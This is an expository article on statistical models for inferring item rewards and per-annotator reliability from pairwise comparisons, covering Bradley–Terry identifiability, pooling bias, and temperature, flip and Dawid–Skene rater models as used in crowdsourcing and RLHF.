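# Jointly identifying a shared reward and per-annotator reliability from pairwise comparisons

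## What is being estimated, and why give each rater a parameter?

In a pairwise comparison, a rater, which may be a person or a program, judges which of two items is better. The items may be web pages, images, policy proposals or answers from a language model. A statistician can use many such judgements to estimate a reward for every item, a number that is higher for better items. Raters differ in care and knowledge, so the judgements also carry information about the raters. The problem of joint identification is whether comparisons alone determine both the reward, which the standard models assume all raters share, and the reliability of each rater.

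The data are N records, each listing the winning item, the losing item and the rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way for crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The records don't show how much better the winner was, but researchers accept that loss because comparing items is easier than grading them. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of reading difficulty, where a rater would otherwise have to place each text in one of twelve American school grades.

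An item's win rate depends on which items it was compared with, so counting wins is not enough to estimate rewards. An item that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong items may be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones. The analyst therefore needs a model that links rewards to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item i has a reward r_i, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j depends only on the gap r_i − r_j:

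P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 1/2, large positive gaps give probabilities close to 1, and large negative gaps give probabilities close to 0.

| Gap r_i − r_j | Probability of preferring i | Odds in favour of i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 to 1 |
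| 0.4 | 59.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1 to 1 |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an even chance and change sign when the two items swap places. The logistic function converts log-odds into a probability, so in the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of i over j are the gap r_i − r_j. The true choice probability for a pair therefore determines the gap.

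Log-odds also add along a chain, so odds multiply. If raters prefer i to j at odds of 2 to 1, and j to k at odds of 3 to 1, the model implies odds of 6 to 1 for i over k, even if nobody has compared those two. Hamilton and colleagues show, following an argument Good published in 1955, that requiring odds to multiply along every chain implies the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a single strength and the log-odds are a difference of strengths.

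The Bradley–Terry model needs far less data than estimating a separate probability for each pair. For a hundred items, which form 4,950 pairs, it has 99 unknowns instead of 4,950. However, no assignment of rewards can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses rock–paper–scissors as the standard counterexample.

### What unlimited data would reveal

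Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards, and hence every choice probability, unchanged, so comparisons can determine only those differences. Analysts handle this shift invariance with a normalisation, a convention that picks one of the equivalent solutions, such as setting a reference item's reward to 0 or making all the rewards sum to 0. The choice doesn't change the differences, but it does affect the reported uncertainty. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance of the estimated rewards, and shows on data that a badly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to the estimates for all the others.

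Because of shift invariance, the rewards themselves are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of everything one could observe determine it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual formal definition for a model with parameters, which is that different parameter values always produce different probability distributions. The Bradley–Terry model does not meet this condition, since the rewards r and r + 5 produce the same distribution. The gap in reward between two items that raters compare is identifiable, because it equals the log-odds of their choices.

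Estimation error is a separate problem from non-identifiability. Suppose raters prefer i to j in 7 out of 10 comparisons. The estimated gap is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.7, so even the sign of the gap is uncertain. With 700 wins out of 1,000, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to 0.07. More data reduce estimation error at a known rate, but they don't help when a quantity is not identifiable. A computer program will usually still return a number for such a quantity, but that number reflects the program's starting point or built-in assumptions. For this reason, Heckman (2023), presenting Lewbel's survey of identification in econometrics, places the study of identification logically before estimation and testing.

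### The comparison graph

The pairs that raters have compared determine which reward gaps the data can identify. In the comparison graph, each node is an item, and an edge joins two items if some rater has compared them. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability for a given graph. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs links any two items, all gaps are identifiable. Each edge fixes one gap, and by the chain rule for log-odds, the gaps along a path add up to the gap between its ends. A normalisation then fixes the one remaining constant. If the graph splits into two separate pieces, adding any constant to every reward in one piece leaves the choice probabilities for all compared pairs unchanged, so the data give no basis for comparing rewards across the pieces.

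Connectedness guarantees that unlimited data would reveal the gaps, but a finite data set can still yield infinite estimates. The standard method, maximum likelihood, selects the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. If an item wins all its comparisons, a higher reward for it always makes the data more probable, so its estimated reward grows without limit. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan describe the symptom as fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for some outcomes.

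The same thing can happen to whole groups of items. Chen and colleagues give an example with four items, here called w, x, y and z. Items w and x have each beaten the other once, and so have y and z. The only results between the two groups are that w beat y and x beat z. Raising the rewards of w and x and lowering those of y and z by the same amount leaves the probabilities of the results within each group unchanged and makes both results between the groups more probable. A larger change always improves the fit further, so the likelihood has no maximum.

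In 1957, Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding this. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates the condition using a graph with arrows from winners to losers. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. If it is, the maximum-likelihood rewards are finite and, after normalisation, unique; otherwise, no such estimates exist.

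Strong connectedness, unlike plain connectedness, depends on the outcomes of the comparisons, so one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses. With only two items and a true reward gap of 3, the better item has about a 62% chance of winning all of the first ten comparisons, which would make its estimated reward infinite. The chance of it winning a hundred in a row is below 1%. If the true rewards are finite and the graph is connected, the problem disappears as each pair is compared more often, so it is a matter of estimation error, not identifiability. Small corrections also remove it. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes one by Conner and Grant, who add a small positive number to every item's count of wins against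 every other. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against each real one. Scores are then always finite, but if one group has never lost to another, the size of the correction determines the gap between their scores.

### What happens when the analyst pools the raters

The basic Bradley–Terry model ignores the third entry of each record, the rater, so a win counts the same whoever awarded it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward to human comparisons and then trains a language model to score well on it, usually does the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method's preference model implicitly assumes all raters choose in the same way.

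Raters are seldom so uniform. Shejole and colleagues attribute unreliable ratings to insufficient knowledge of the subject, too little time or effort, and spamming, in which workers click through tasks just to get paid. Chen and colleagues add raters who misunderstand the instructions and so pick the worse item most of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699 for the small group of raters behind HelpSteer2, a collection of human judgements on language-model answers. For the larger collection MultiPref, the mean score is 0.646, and the lowest scores belong mainly to people who judged very few pairs, so part of the spread is estimation error. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a different model to 227 MultiPref raters and places most of them close to 1, with a persistent tail of much lower values. Both papers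 find weak raters in MultiPref, but their typical scores differ widely, which suggests that a reliability score depends as much on the model as on the rater.

A platform can measure each worker's reliability directly by testing them on gold pairs, whose correct order it already knows. Shejole and colleagues object that such pairs are often unavailable and that paying workers to answer them is costly. Without gold pairs, the analyst can pool the raters and hope that their errors average out, or estimate reliability and the reward together from the same comparisons.

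Pooling can go badly wrong even with honest raters and plenty of data. Suppose that rater k prefers i to j with probability σ(β_k(r_i − r_j)), one of several ways to describe reliability. The rationality parameter β_k sets how strongly the rater's choices respond to reward gaps. At β_k = 0 the rater chooses at random, and the larger β_k is, the more often the rater picks the better item. Suppose also that there are three items, where a has a true reward 1 higher than o, and c has a true reward 2 higher than o, so c is the best. A careful rater with β = 2 compares only a with o, and a careless rater with β = 0.2 compares only c with o.

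| Rater | β | Pair | True gap | Prefers the better item | Gap in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | a and o | 1 | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| Careless | 0.2 | c and o | 2 | 59.9% | 0.4 |

The pooled Bradley–Terry fit takes the log-odds of each pair as its gap. It puts a at 2.0 above o and c at 0.4 above o, so it wrongly ranks a above c. Nobody has compared a with c, but subtracting the two gaps leaves a at 1.6 above c, which implies an 83% probability that a rater prefers a. The careful rater would prefer c 88% of the time.

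The graph is connected, each item has both won and lost, and the pooled rewards are finite and unique, so none of the problems described earlier applies here. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair at these rates, the estimated lead of a over c is 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.12, and more data would only tighten the estimate around the wrong value. Wu and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores converge to the true ones as the number of raters grows, but their proof makes two assumptions that this example breaks: that all raters respond to gaps in the same way, and that every rater sees each pair with the same relative frequency.

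The ranking error requires both a difference in reliability and an uneven split of comparisons between the raters. If each rater had made half the comparisons of each pair, they would have preferred a to o 71.5% of the time and c to o 79.0% of the time, giving pooled gaps of 0.92 and 1.33. The fit would have understated c's lead but ranked the items correctly. Pooling is most harmful when reliability varies across the comparison graph, because the analyst then mistakes a difference between raters for a difference between items. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, warn of the same distortion in human evaluations of image and text generators, and they also give each rater a parameter.

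Such a parameter lets the model represent what happened in the example, but the data do not single out that explanation. The observed log-odds fix only two products: the careful rater's β times the gap between a and o is 2, and the careless rater's β times the gap between c and o is 0.4. The true values satisfy both equations, but so does the pooled answer, in which both raters have β = 1, a lies 2 above o, and c lies 0.4 above o. The true values make c the best item, while the pooled answer makes a the best. More judgements by the same raters on the same pairs could not decide between these explanations, but enough judgements by either rater on the other's pair would.

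This raises the questions of which of a rater's parameters we can separate from the reward using comparisons, and how much different raters' comparisons must overlap, in items or in pairs, to make this possible.

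## In what ways can unreliability be written into the model?

Any parameter for a rater's reliability assumes something about how raters make mistakes. In the pooling example, the careless rater's β of 0.2 weakened every preference, but that rater would still do better on pairs with a large reward gap than on pairs with a small one. A rater who has misread the instructions may pick the worse item however obvious the difference is. Most of the literature uses one of three families of model: the temperature model, the flip model and the pairwise Dawid–Skene model. They differ mainly in how a rater's error rate changes as the gap grows.

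### Temperature: noise in the rater's perception

The two raters in the pooling example followed the temperature model:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(β_k(r_i − r_j)).

The name comes from physics, where 1/β acts as a temperature and a higher temperature means more disorder. At β_k = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive the formula from an account of judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In Thurstone's account, a rater has only a noisy impression of each item's reward and picks the item with the higher impression. Jin and colleagues let the amount of noise depend on the rater, so that rater k's impression of item i is

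z_i = r_i + ε_i / β_k,

where ε_i is random noise with the same distribution for everyone. Doubling β_k halves the rater's noise. The rater prefers i to j if z_i is greater than z_j, which happens exactly when ε_j − ε_i is less than β_k(r_i − r_j). The choice probability therefore depends on how the difference between two noise terms is distributed. If each term follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference follows the logistic distribution, and the result is the formula with σ. The noise is fresh in every comparison, so the same rater may answer differently when the same pair comes round again.

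Normally distributed noise gives a Gaussian variant, Φ(β_k(r_i − r_j)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 2, the Gaussian variant gives 76.0% and the logistic version 73.1%. Much of this difference is due to scale, because the logistic distribution is wider. Dividing β by about 1.28 in the Gaussian formula brings the two within about two percentage points. Chen and colleagues considered normal noise for their own model but chose the logistic form because it is faster to compute and performs about as well.

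The temperature model is older than this derivation. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) used it for students who grade each other's coursework, partly so that teachers could give marks for careful grading. The model also has roots in item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models exam answers. There, the standard formula for the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to arenas, platforms where people compare answers from two language models. The rater replaces the exam question, and β_k is the rater's discrimination. When two items have equal reward, a small increase in one item's reward raises its chance of winning by about β_k/4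 times the increase, so a rater with a high β is more sensitive to small improvements.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models that act as raters. They name a 2016 study by Otani and colleagues as a forerunner. Otani and colleagues gave each rater a discrimination parameter when ranking machine translation systems against fixed references.

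Authors disagree about which β makes a rater perfect. Shejole and colleagues restrict β to the range from −1 to 1 and call a rater with β = 1 perfect, although such a rater still makes Bradley–Terry errors. Where β has no upper limit, the chance that a rater picks the worse item falls toward zero as β grows. Part of this disagreement is only about the units of the reward.

### Flip: a correct answer reported in reverse

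Chen and colleagues built their model, Crowd-BT, on a different kind of failure. They define η_k as the probability that rater k agrees with the true preference for a pair, and they let the Bradley–Terry model generate that true preference. Two chance events therefore lie behind every answer. The pair first produces an outcome, which favours i with probability σ(r_i − r_j). The rater then reports this outcome with probability η_k and its reverse with probability 1 − η_k. A rater can arrive at i by either route, so the two probabilities add:

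P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_j − r_i).

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) compares the first event to a match that the weaker player wins by luck. The upset is a real result, which an unreliable worker may then misreport.

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 always reports the opposite of the Bradley–Terry outcome. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with rewards r and weight η_k, the other with rewards −r and weight 1 − η_k. Descriptions of η vary between papers. Jin and colleagues introduce it as the probability of a mistake, but in their formula it is the probability of a correct report, as in Crowd-BT. Raman and Joachims use the same letter for a temperature parameter.

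Flips put a ceiling on accuracy. As the gap grows, σ(r_i − r_j) approaches 1 and the choice probability approaches η_k, so a rater with η = 0.8 gets one in five of even the easiest pairs wrong. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour, sets the same ceiling for all raters by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random. The paper's reason is that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when the difference is extreme. Half of the random answers match the unflipped answer, so this assumption is the flip model with η = 0.95 for everyone. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a version that estimates the chance of a random answer from the data, and says the 2017 paper does not explain its choice of 10%.

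### Pairwise Dawid–Skene: one hidden answer for each pair

The third family goes back to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of observers who classify the same cases when there is no answer key. For comparisons, the cases are pairs of items, and the classes are "i is better" and "j is better". Each pair has one correct answer, which the analyst cannot see. Rater k gives that answer with a fixed probability q_k, the rater's accuracy, regardless of the size of the gap between the items.

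This basic version contains no reward. It treats every pair separately, so the correct answers can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. To include a reward, an analyst must add an assumption that links the pairs through their items.

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, give each rater a personal probability of flipping the hidden answer to a comparison. The difference between the two items' rewards determines how likely each hidden answer is, and an item's reward is a weighted sum of its measured features. They fit the model with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between calculating how probable each hidden answer is, given the current feature weights and flip probabilities, and re-estimating the weights and flip probabilities from those calculations. In a test on wines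 with six simulated raters, whose true flip probabilities rose from 5% to 30% in equal steps, the method returned values from 3.2% to 27.3% and put the raters in the right order.

For a single rater, averaging over the two possible hidden answers gives the Crowd-BT formula. The models differ when several raters judge the same pair, because in Gupta and Narayanan's model all raters respond to one hidden answer, whereas Crowd-BT generates a new outcome for each judgement. If the gap is 0.5 and two raters each report correctly 80% of the time, they agree 51% of the time under Crowd-BT and 68% of the time with a shared hidden answer. Repeated judgements of the same pairs could therefore show which model is closer to the truth, which is impossible with only one judgement per pair.

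Gupta and Narayanan also relax the assumption of a fixed error rate. They cluster the pairs by the difference between the two items' features and give each rater a separate flip probability in each cluster. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digit images, using five computer classifiers as raters to order each pair by digit value. With a constant flip probability, the method recovered 78.1% of the correct orders, about the same as a majority vote at 78.0%. Letting the probability vary by cluster raised the figure to 79.7%. They report the gain as statistically significant, but they overstate its certainty by treating 370,000 comparisons among only 1,000 images as independent samples. The result still fits the expectation that some pairs are harder to order than others, even for a program.

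### Where the three models disagree

The table gives the probability of choosing the better item for one rater from each family.

| Model | Rater | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 6 | As the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | β = 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.731 | 0.953 | approaches 1 |
| Flip | η = 0.8 | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.799 | approaches 0.8 |
| Pairwise Dawid–Skene | accuracy 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | stays at 0.8 |

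The temperature model describes imprecise perception, as when a teacher can easily tell a good essay from a bad one but struggles to separate two good ones. The flip model suits lapses of attention, mouse slips and misread instructions, which cause errors on easy and hard pairs alike. A constant error rate is most plausible when every pair has a clear answer and difficulty hardly varies. It is least plausible for two nearly identical items, because a Dawid–Skene rater with accuracy 0.8 would still pick the better one 80% of the time.

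The temperature and flip raters in the table are almost indistinguishable at gaps of 0.5 and 2. At a gap of 2, their probabilities differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. Even an analyst who already knew the gap and both parameters, and had only to decide which of the two raters produced the answers, would need more than 100,000 judgements for this difference to reach twice its standard error. At a gap of 6, about 30 judgements would be enough. A data set in which all the items are of similar quality therefore contains very little information about which family is right, and the analyst has to choose between them mostly on prior belief.

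For language-model raters, Xu and colleagues model reliability as the ability to tell items apart rather than as honesty, which they associate with flips. They argue that flips describe these raters poorly because language models rarely behave like adversaries. This does not rule out the flip model, since a rater with η between 0.5 and 1 need not be an adversary and may only lapse occasionally. In that range, the two models differ in whether the rater still makes mistakes on very easy pairs.

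Some researchers include both kinds of error. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, simulated raters choose according to a temperature model, and the program then flips each answer with probability ε. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses the same scheme for simulated crowds, with β between 0.1 and 10 and ε between 0 and 0.2 for each user. These ranges produce error rates mainly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. This match supports the overall error rate but not the mix of β and ε, because many combinations produce the same rate. The two are hardest to separate when items are nearly equal, because the chance of a correct choice then depends on β and ε only through the product (1 − 2ε)β. A rater with a high β whose answers are often flipped can therefore look the same as one with a lower β whose answers are never flipped.

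### Spammers, adversaries and longer rankings

Chen and colleagues preferred flips to noise partly because of a weakness they saw in an earlier model by Volkovs and Zemel, which represents a rater's quality as a variance. Because a variance cannot be negative, the rater's choices approach a coin toss as it grows but never become worse than one. A rater who picks the worse item 90% of the time is therefore hard to tell from a spammer in such a model, and the analyst discards answers that would be highly informative if reversed. In Crowd-BT, a spammer has η near 0.5 and an adversary has η near 0.

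Allowing β to be negative answers the objection. Jin and colleagues justify the negative sign by supposing that an adversarial rater replaces each reward r_i with C − r_i for some constant C. The constant cancels when the rater compares two items, and the gap changes sign. The size of β measures how well the rater perceives the items, and its sign shows whether the rater reports the perceived order or its reverse. Liu and colleagues also treat a rater with a negative β as anomalous. The two models still differ in how often an adversary can pick the worse item. At a gap of 2, a rater with β = −2 does so 98.2% of the time, whereas a flip rater does so at most 88.1% of the time, the Bradley–Terry probability for that gap.

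Raman and Joachims allow only positive values of β, as do Xu and colleagues, which suits raters who are careless but honest. Chen and colleagues' objection applies in full under this restriction. If negative values are allowed, the analyst has to decide which raters are the adversaries, because reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Jin and colleagues also object that flips do not extend naturally to rankings of more than two items. A rater with noisy impressions can rank any number of items by sorting the impressions. If the noise is Gumbel, the result is the Plackett–Luce model, a standard ranking model that reduces to Bradley–Terry for two items. A flip has an obvious meaning only for a pair, where there is exactly one wrong answer. Four items have 24 possible orders, and if one of them is correct, the flip model does not specify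 which of the other 23 the rater will report. An analyst could add a rule, such as reversing the whole list, but a lapse of attention is unlikely to produce a perfect reversal. The objection matters for peer grading, where students rank several pieces of work, but it has little force when the data consist only of pairs.

### Raters who respond to the layout

None of the three families can represent a worker who always clicks the item on the left. If the platform places items at random, such a worker is right about half the time. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT then estimates an η close to 0.5 and can extract nothing from the worker's answers, even when a real preference lies behind some of them. Their model, FactorBT, adds a term for features of the task that should not matter. If position is the only such feature, the formula is

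P(k prefers i to j) = w_k σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − w_k) σ(b_k x).

In FactorBT, rater k compares the items as in the Bradley–Terry model with probability w_k and otherwise responds to the layout. The variable x is +1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_k measures how strongly rater k favors the left-hand item. Further terms can cover features such as background design. If b_k is 0, the response to the layout is a coin toss, and FactorBT becomes a flip model with η_k = (1 + w_k)/2. That value is always above 0.5, so FactorBT does not account for a rater who deliberately reverses the order.

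Bugakova and colleagues tested the model on 13,856 judgements of reading difficulty by 624 workers, to which they added simulated workers who always chose the text shown first. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable even when there were as many simulated workers as real ones, while every other method became less accurate. FactorBT was also the most accurate method before they added any simulated workers, which they take as evidence of position bias in the original data. In a comparison of two search engines, however, they added a mixture of workers who favoured the left side and workers who favoured one engine, and Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT, a result they do not explain. Evidently, naming the right irrelevant features in advance does not guarantee the best estimate.

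### A rater factor times a pair factor

In each of the three main families, some measure of how strongly rater k favours i over j is the product of one number for the rater and one for the pair. In the temperature model, that measure is the log-odds, which equal β_k(r_i − r_j).

The other two models are conveniently described by the margin 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the rater prefers i. The margin is the chance of choosing i minus the chance of choosing j, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model it equals tanh((r_i − r_j)/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. The flip model keeps this margin with probability η_k and reverses its sign otherwise, which multiplies it by η_k − (1 − η_k), or 2η_k − 1. In the pairwise Dawid–Skene model, the margin given the hidden answer is 2q_k − 1 if i is the better item and 1 − 2q_k if j is.

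| Model | Measure of preference | Rater factor | Pair factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | log-odds | β_k | r_i − r_j |
| Flip | 2p − 1 | 2η_k − 1 | tanh((r_i − r_j)/2) |
| Pairwise Dawid–Skene | 2p − 1 | 2q_k − 1 | +1 or −1 |

In the table, a spammer's rater factor is 0 in all three models, and an adversary's is negative. As gaps grow, tanh((r_i − r_j)/2) approaches +1 or −1, so a flip model in which every gap is very large behaves like a Dawid–Skene model. Its pair factor then records which item is better but not by how much.

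An analyst can test the product form if two raters judge the same pairs often enough. The ratio of their log-odds should be the same for every pair under the temperature model, as should the ratio of their margins under the flip model. For example, raters with β = 2 and β = 0.5 should have log-odds in the ratio 4 to 1 whether the pair is easy or hard. FactorBT has no constant ratio, because its margin is the sum of a preference term and a layout term. The simulated raters in *B-Pref* do not have one either, because their margin is (1 − 2ε_k) tanh(β_k(r_i − r_j)/2), with one rater parameter outside the tanh and another inside it.

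As the pooling example showed, factors cannot be recovered from their product alone, so whether the comparisons can separate reliability from reward depends on the values each model allows the factors to take.

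## Can reliability be separated from the scale of the reward?

In the temperature model, comparisons cannot completely separate reliability from the scale of the reward. They reveal the raters' relative reliability and the relative sizes of the reward gaps, but no number of comparisons reveals the overall scale. The flip model does not have this ambiguity, so unlimited data would reveal both the flip probabilities and the scale. However, the evidence for them is weak and depends on the exact shape of the curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities.

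### The scale symmetry of the temperature model

Take any positive number c, multiply every reward by c and divide every rater's β by c. The log-odds with which rater k prefers i to j become

(β_k/c)(c·r_i − c·r_j) = β_k(r_i − r_j),

which is their original value. Since the log-odds determine every choice probability, no comparison by any rater can tell the old parameters from the new ones. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β values of 2 and 0.5 fit any data set exactly as well as rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β values of 0.2 and 0.05. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers players' rewards from how they play, gives the intuition: a very rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

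Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from the shift, this is the only information missing. They assume that every rater compares every pair and that at least two items differ in reward. The argument is short if all β are positive. Suppose that rewards r with parameters β and rewards r′ with parameters β′ give the same choice probabilities. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the log-odds must agree as well:

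β_k(r_i − r_j) = β′_k(r′_i − r′_j) for every rater k and every pair i, j.

Pick two items a and o with different rewards and rearrange:

(r′_a − r′_o)/(r_a − r_o) = β_k/β′_k.

The left side does not depend on the rater, so the right side must be the same number c for all raters, and β′_k = β_k/c. Substituting this into the first equation gives r′_i − r′_j = c(r_i − r_j) for every pair. The two solutions therefore differ only by a shift and a change of scale. If β may be negative, c may be negative too, which gives the reflection.

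Therefore, n + m − 2 of the n + m parameters for n items and m raters are identifiable. The largest data set that Xu and colleagues collected has 45 language models and 18 judges, so 61 of the 63 parameters are identifiable.

Unlimited data would determine three quantities that do not change with c: the ratio of two raters' β, the ratio of two reward gaps, and the product of a rater's β and a reward gap. Suppose one rater prefers i to j 88.1% of the time and another does so 62.2% of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so the first rater's β is four times the second's, whatever the gap between i and j.

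*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) states that if all trainers share the same utilities, their choices identify the ratios of their rationality parameters without any calibration data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the rationality coefficient β is not identifiable without a calibration reward function, meaning a reward whose values the analyst already knows. Both are correct, and they are compatible because the survey is about the level of β, while *Relatively Rational* is about ratios between people. With a single rater there is no ratio to estimate, so comparisons contain no information about that rater's β, and the usual practice of setting it to 1 does not worsen the fit.

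### What each normalisation makes the numbers mean

A program that reports rewards and β values has to pick one scale. The table compares several choices on the same data. Two raters, A and B, compare three evenly spaced items. Between neighbouring items, A's log-odds are 2 and B's are 0.5. The last two rows assume enough data to estimate these log-odds precisely.

| Normalisation | β of A | β of B | Gap between neighbours |
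|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed at β = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average log β at zero | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rewards at unit root-mean-square | 1.63 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Normal priors, standard deviation 1 for rewards and for β | 1.66 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Normal priors, standard deviation 1 for rewards and 2 for β | 2.34 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In every row A's β is four times B's, and A's β times the gap is 2.

Fixing one rater at β = 1 makes the reward gaps equal to that rater's log-odds, and every other β becomes a multiple of the reference rater's. This is easy to interpret, but it requires a reference rater who judged many pairs well. If the reference rater's responses are close to random, the uncertainty about that rater spreads to every other estimate.

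Xu and colleagues instead make the logarithms of β average zero, so that β = 1 describes a rater at the geometric mean of the panel. The reward gap between two items is then that rater's log-odds of preferring the item with the higher reward, so the unit of reward depends on who is on the panel. In one pool of eight language-model judges, the estimates of β run from 0.046, for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to 3.511, for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If the DeepSeek judge were removed and the log-odds of the other seven stayed the same, their β values would all fall by a factor of 1.55, taking the top judge from 3.51 to 2.26, and all the rewards would grow by the same factor.

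Raters who answer nearly at random have the most influence on this unit, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number. In the example with A and B, adding a third rater whose log-odds between neighbours are 0.001 raises A's β from 2 to 20. In another fit, Xu and colleagues excluded a judge with an estimated β near zero because of numerical instability.

Shejole and colleagues set the unit of reward by the spread of the items' rewards. After each round of their algorithm, they centre the rewards at zero, rescale them so that their root mean square is 1, and rescale the β values to compensate. A rater's β is then the log-odds that the rater prefers the higher-reward item when two items' rewards differ by 1, the typical distance of an item from the average. β no longer depends on who else is on the panel, but it does depend on which items are included. If a fourth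 item joins the three in the table, five neighbour gaps below the worst of them, A's β rises from 1.63 to 5.39, even though A's behaviour on the original items is unchanged.

*AGORA* (2026), which combines numerical ratings from several language-model judges, uses a related convention from item response theory. It treats item quality as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a judge's discrimination is the change in the log-odds of a higher rating when quality increases by one standard deviation.

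A Bayesian prior, which is a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to the parameters before seeing the data, also selects a scale. Suppose that the rewards have a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation s_r, and the β values one with standard deviation s_β. The most probable parameters after seeing the data balance a good fit against the penalty

½ Σ r_i²/s_r² + ½ Σ β_k²/s_β².

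Multiplying the rewards by c and dividing the β values by c does not change the fit, but it multiplies the penalty's first term by c² and divides the second by c². The penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, which sets the scale. Doubling s_β multiplies every estimated β by √2 and divides every reward by √2 (see the last two rows of the table). The prior's influence on the scale never fades as data accumulate, unlike in most Bayesian analyses, because the data contain no information about the scale.

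A prior on β alone would not select a scale, because the penalty would keep falling as the β values shrank toward zero and the rewards grew. Shejole and colleagues put a normal prior on β but also fix the spread of the rewards, so the prior serves instead to pull the estimates for workers with few comparisons toward zero.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) lets judges differ in their preferences as well as their sensitivity, so it needs more normalisation. It defines the shared reward as the average of the judges' individual Bradley–Terry scores. A judge's sensitivity then measures how strongly that judge follows this consensus, so reliability here means agreement with the panel. If the judges' scores cancel out when averaged, there is no consensus to measure sensitivity against.

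### "Perfect" raters

Shejole and colleagues call a rater with β = 1 "perfect", but this is a convention. Such a rater picks the worse of two items 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. If the analyst halves every reward, the same rater makes the same errors but has β = 2, twice the "perfect" value.

Shejole and colleagues' upper limit of 1 on β is harmless while the scale of the rewards is free, because the analyst can enlarge the rewards until the best rater's β is no more than 1. If the spread of the rewards is fixed, however, the limit restricts how reliable a rater can be. Three evenly spaced items with unit root-mean-square reward have a gap of 2.45 between the best and the worst, so a rater with β of at most 1 could choose correctly between those two no more than 92% of the time. A rater who does so 99% of the time needs a β of about 1.9. Their formula for updating β contains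 no cap, so their program might not enforce the limit.

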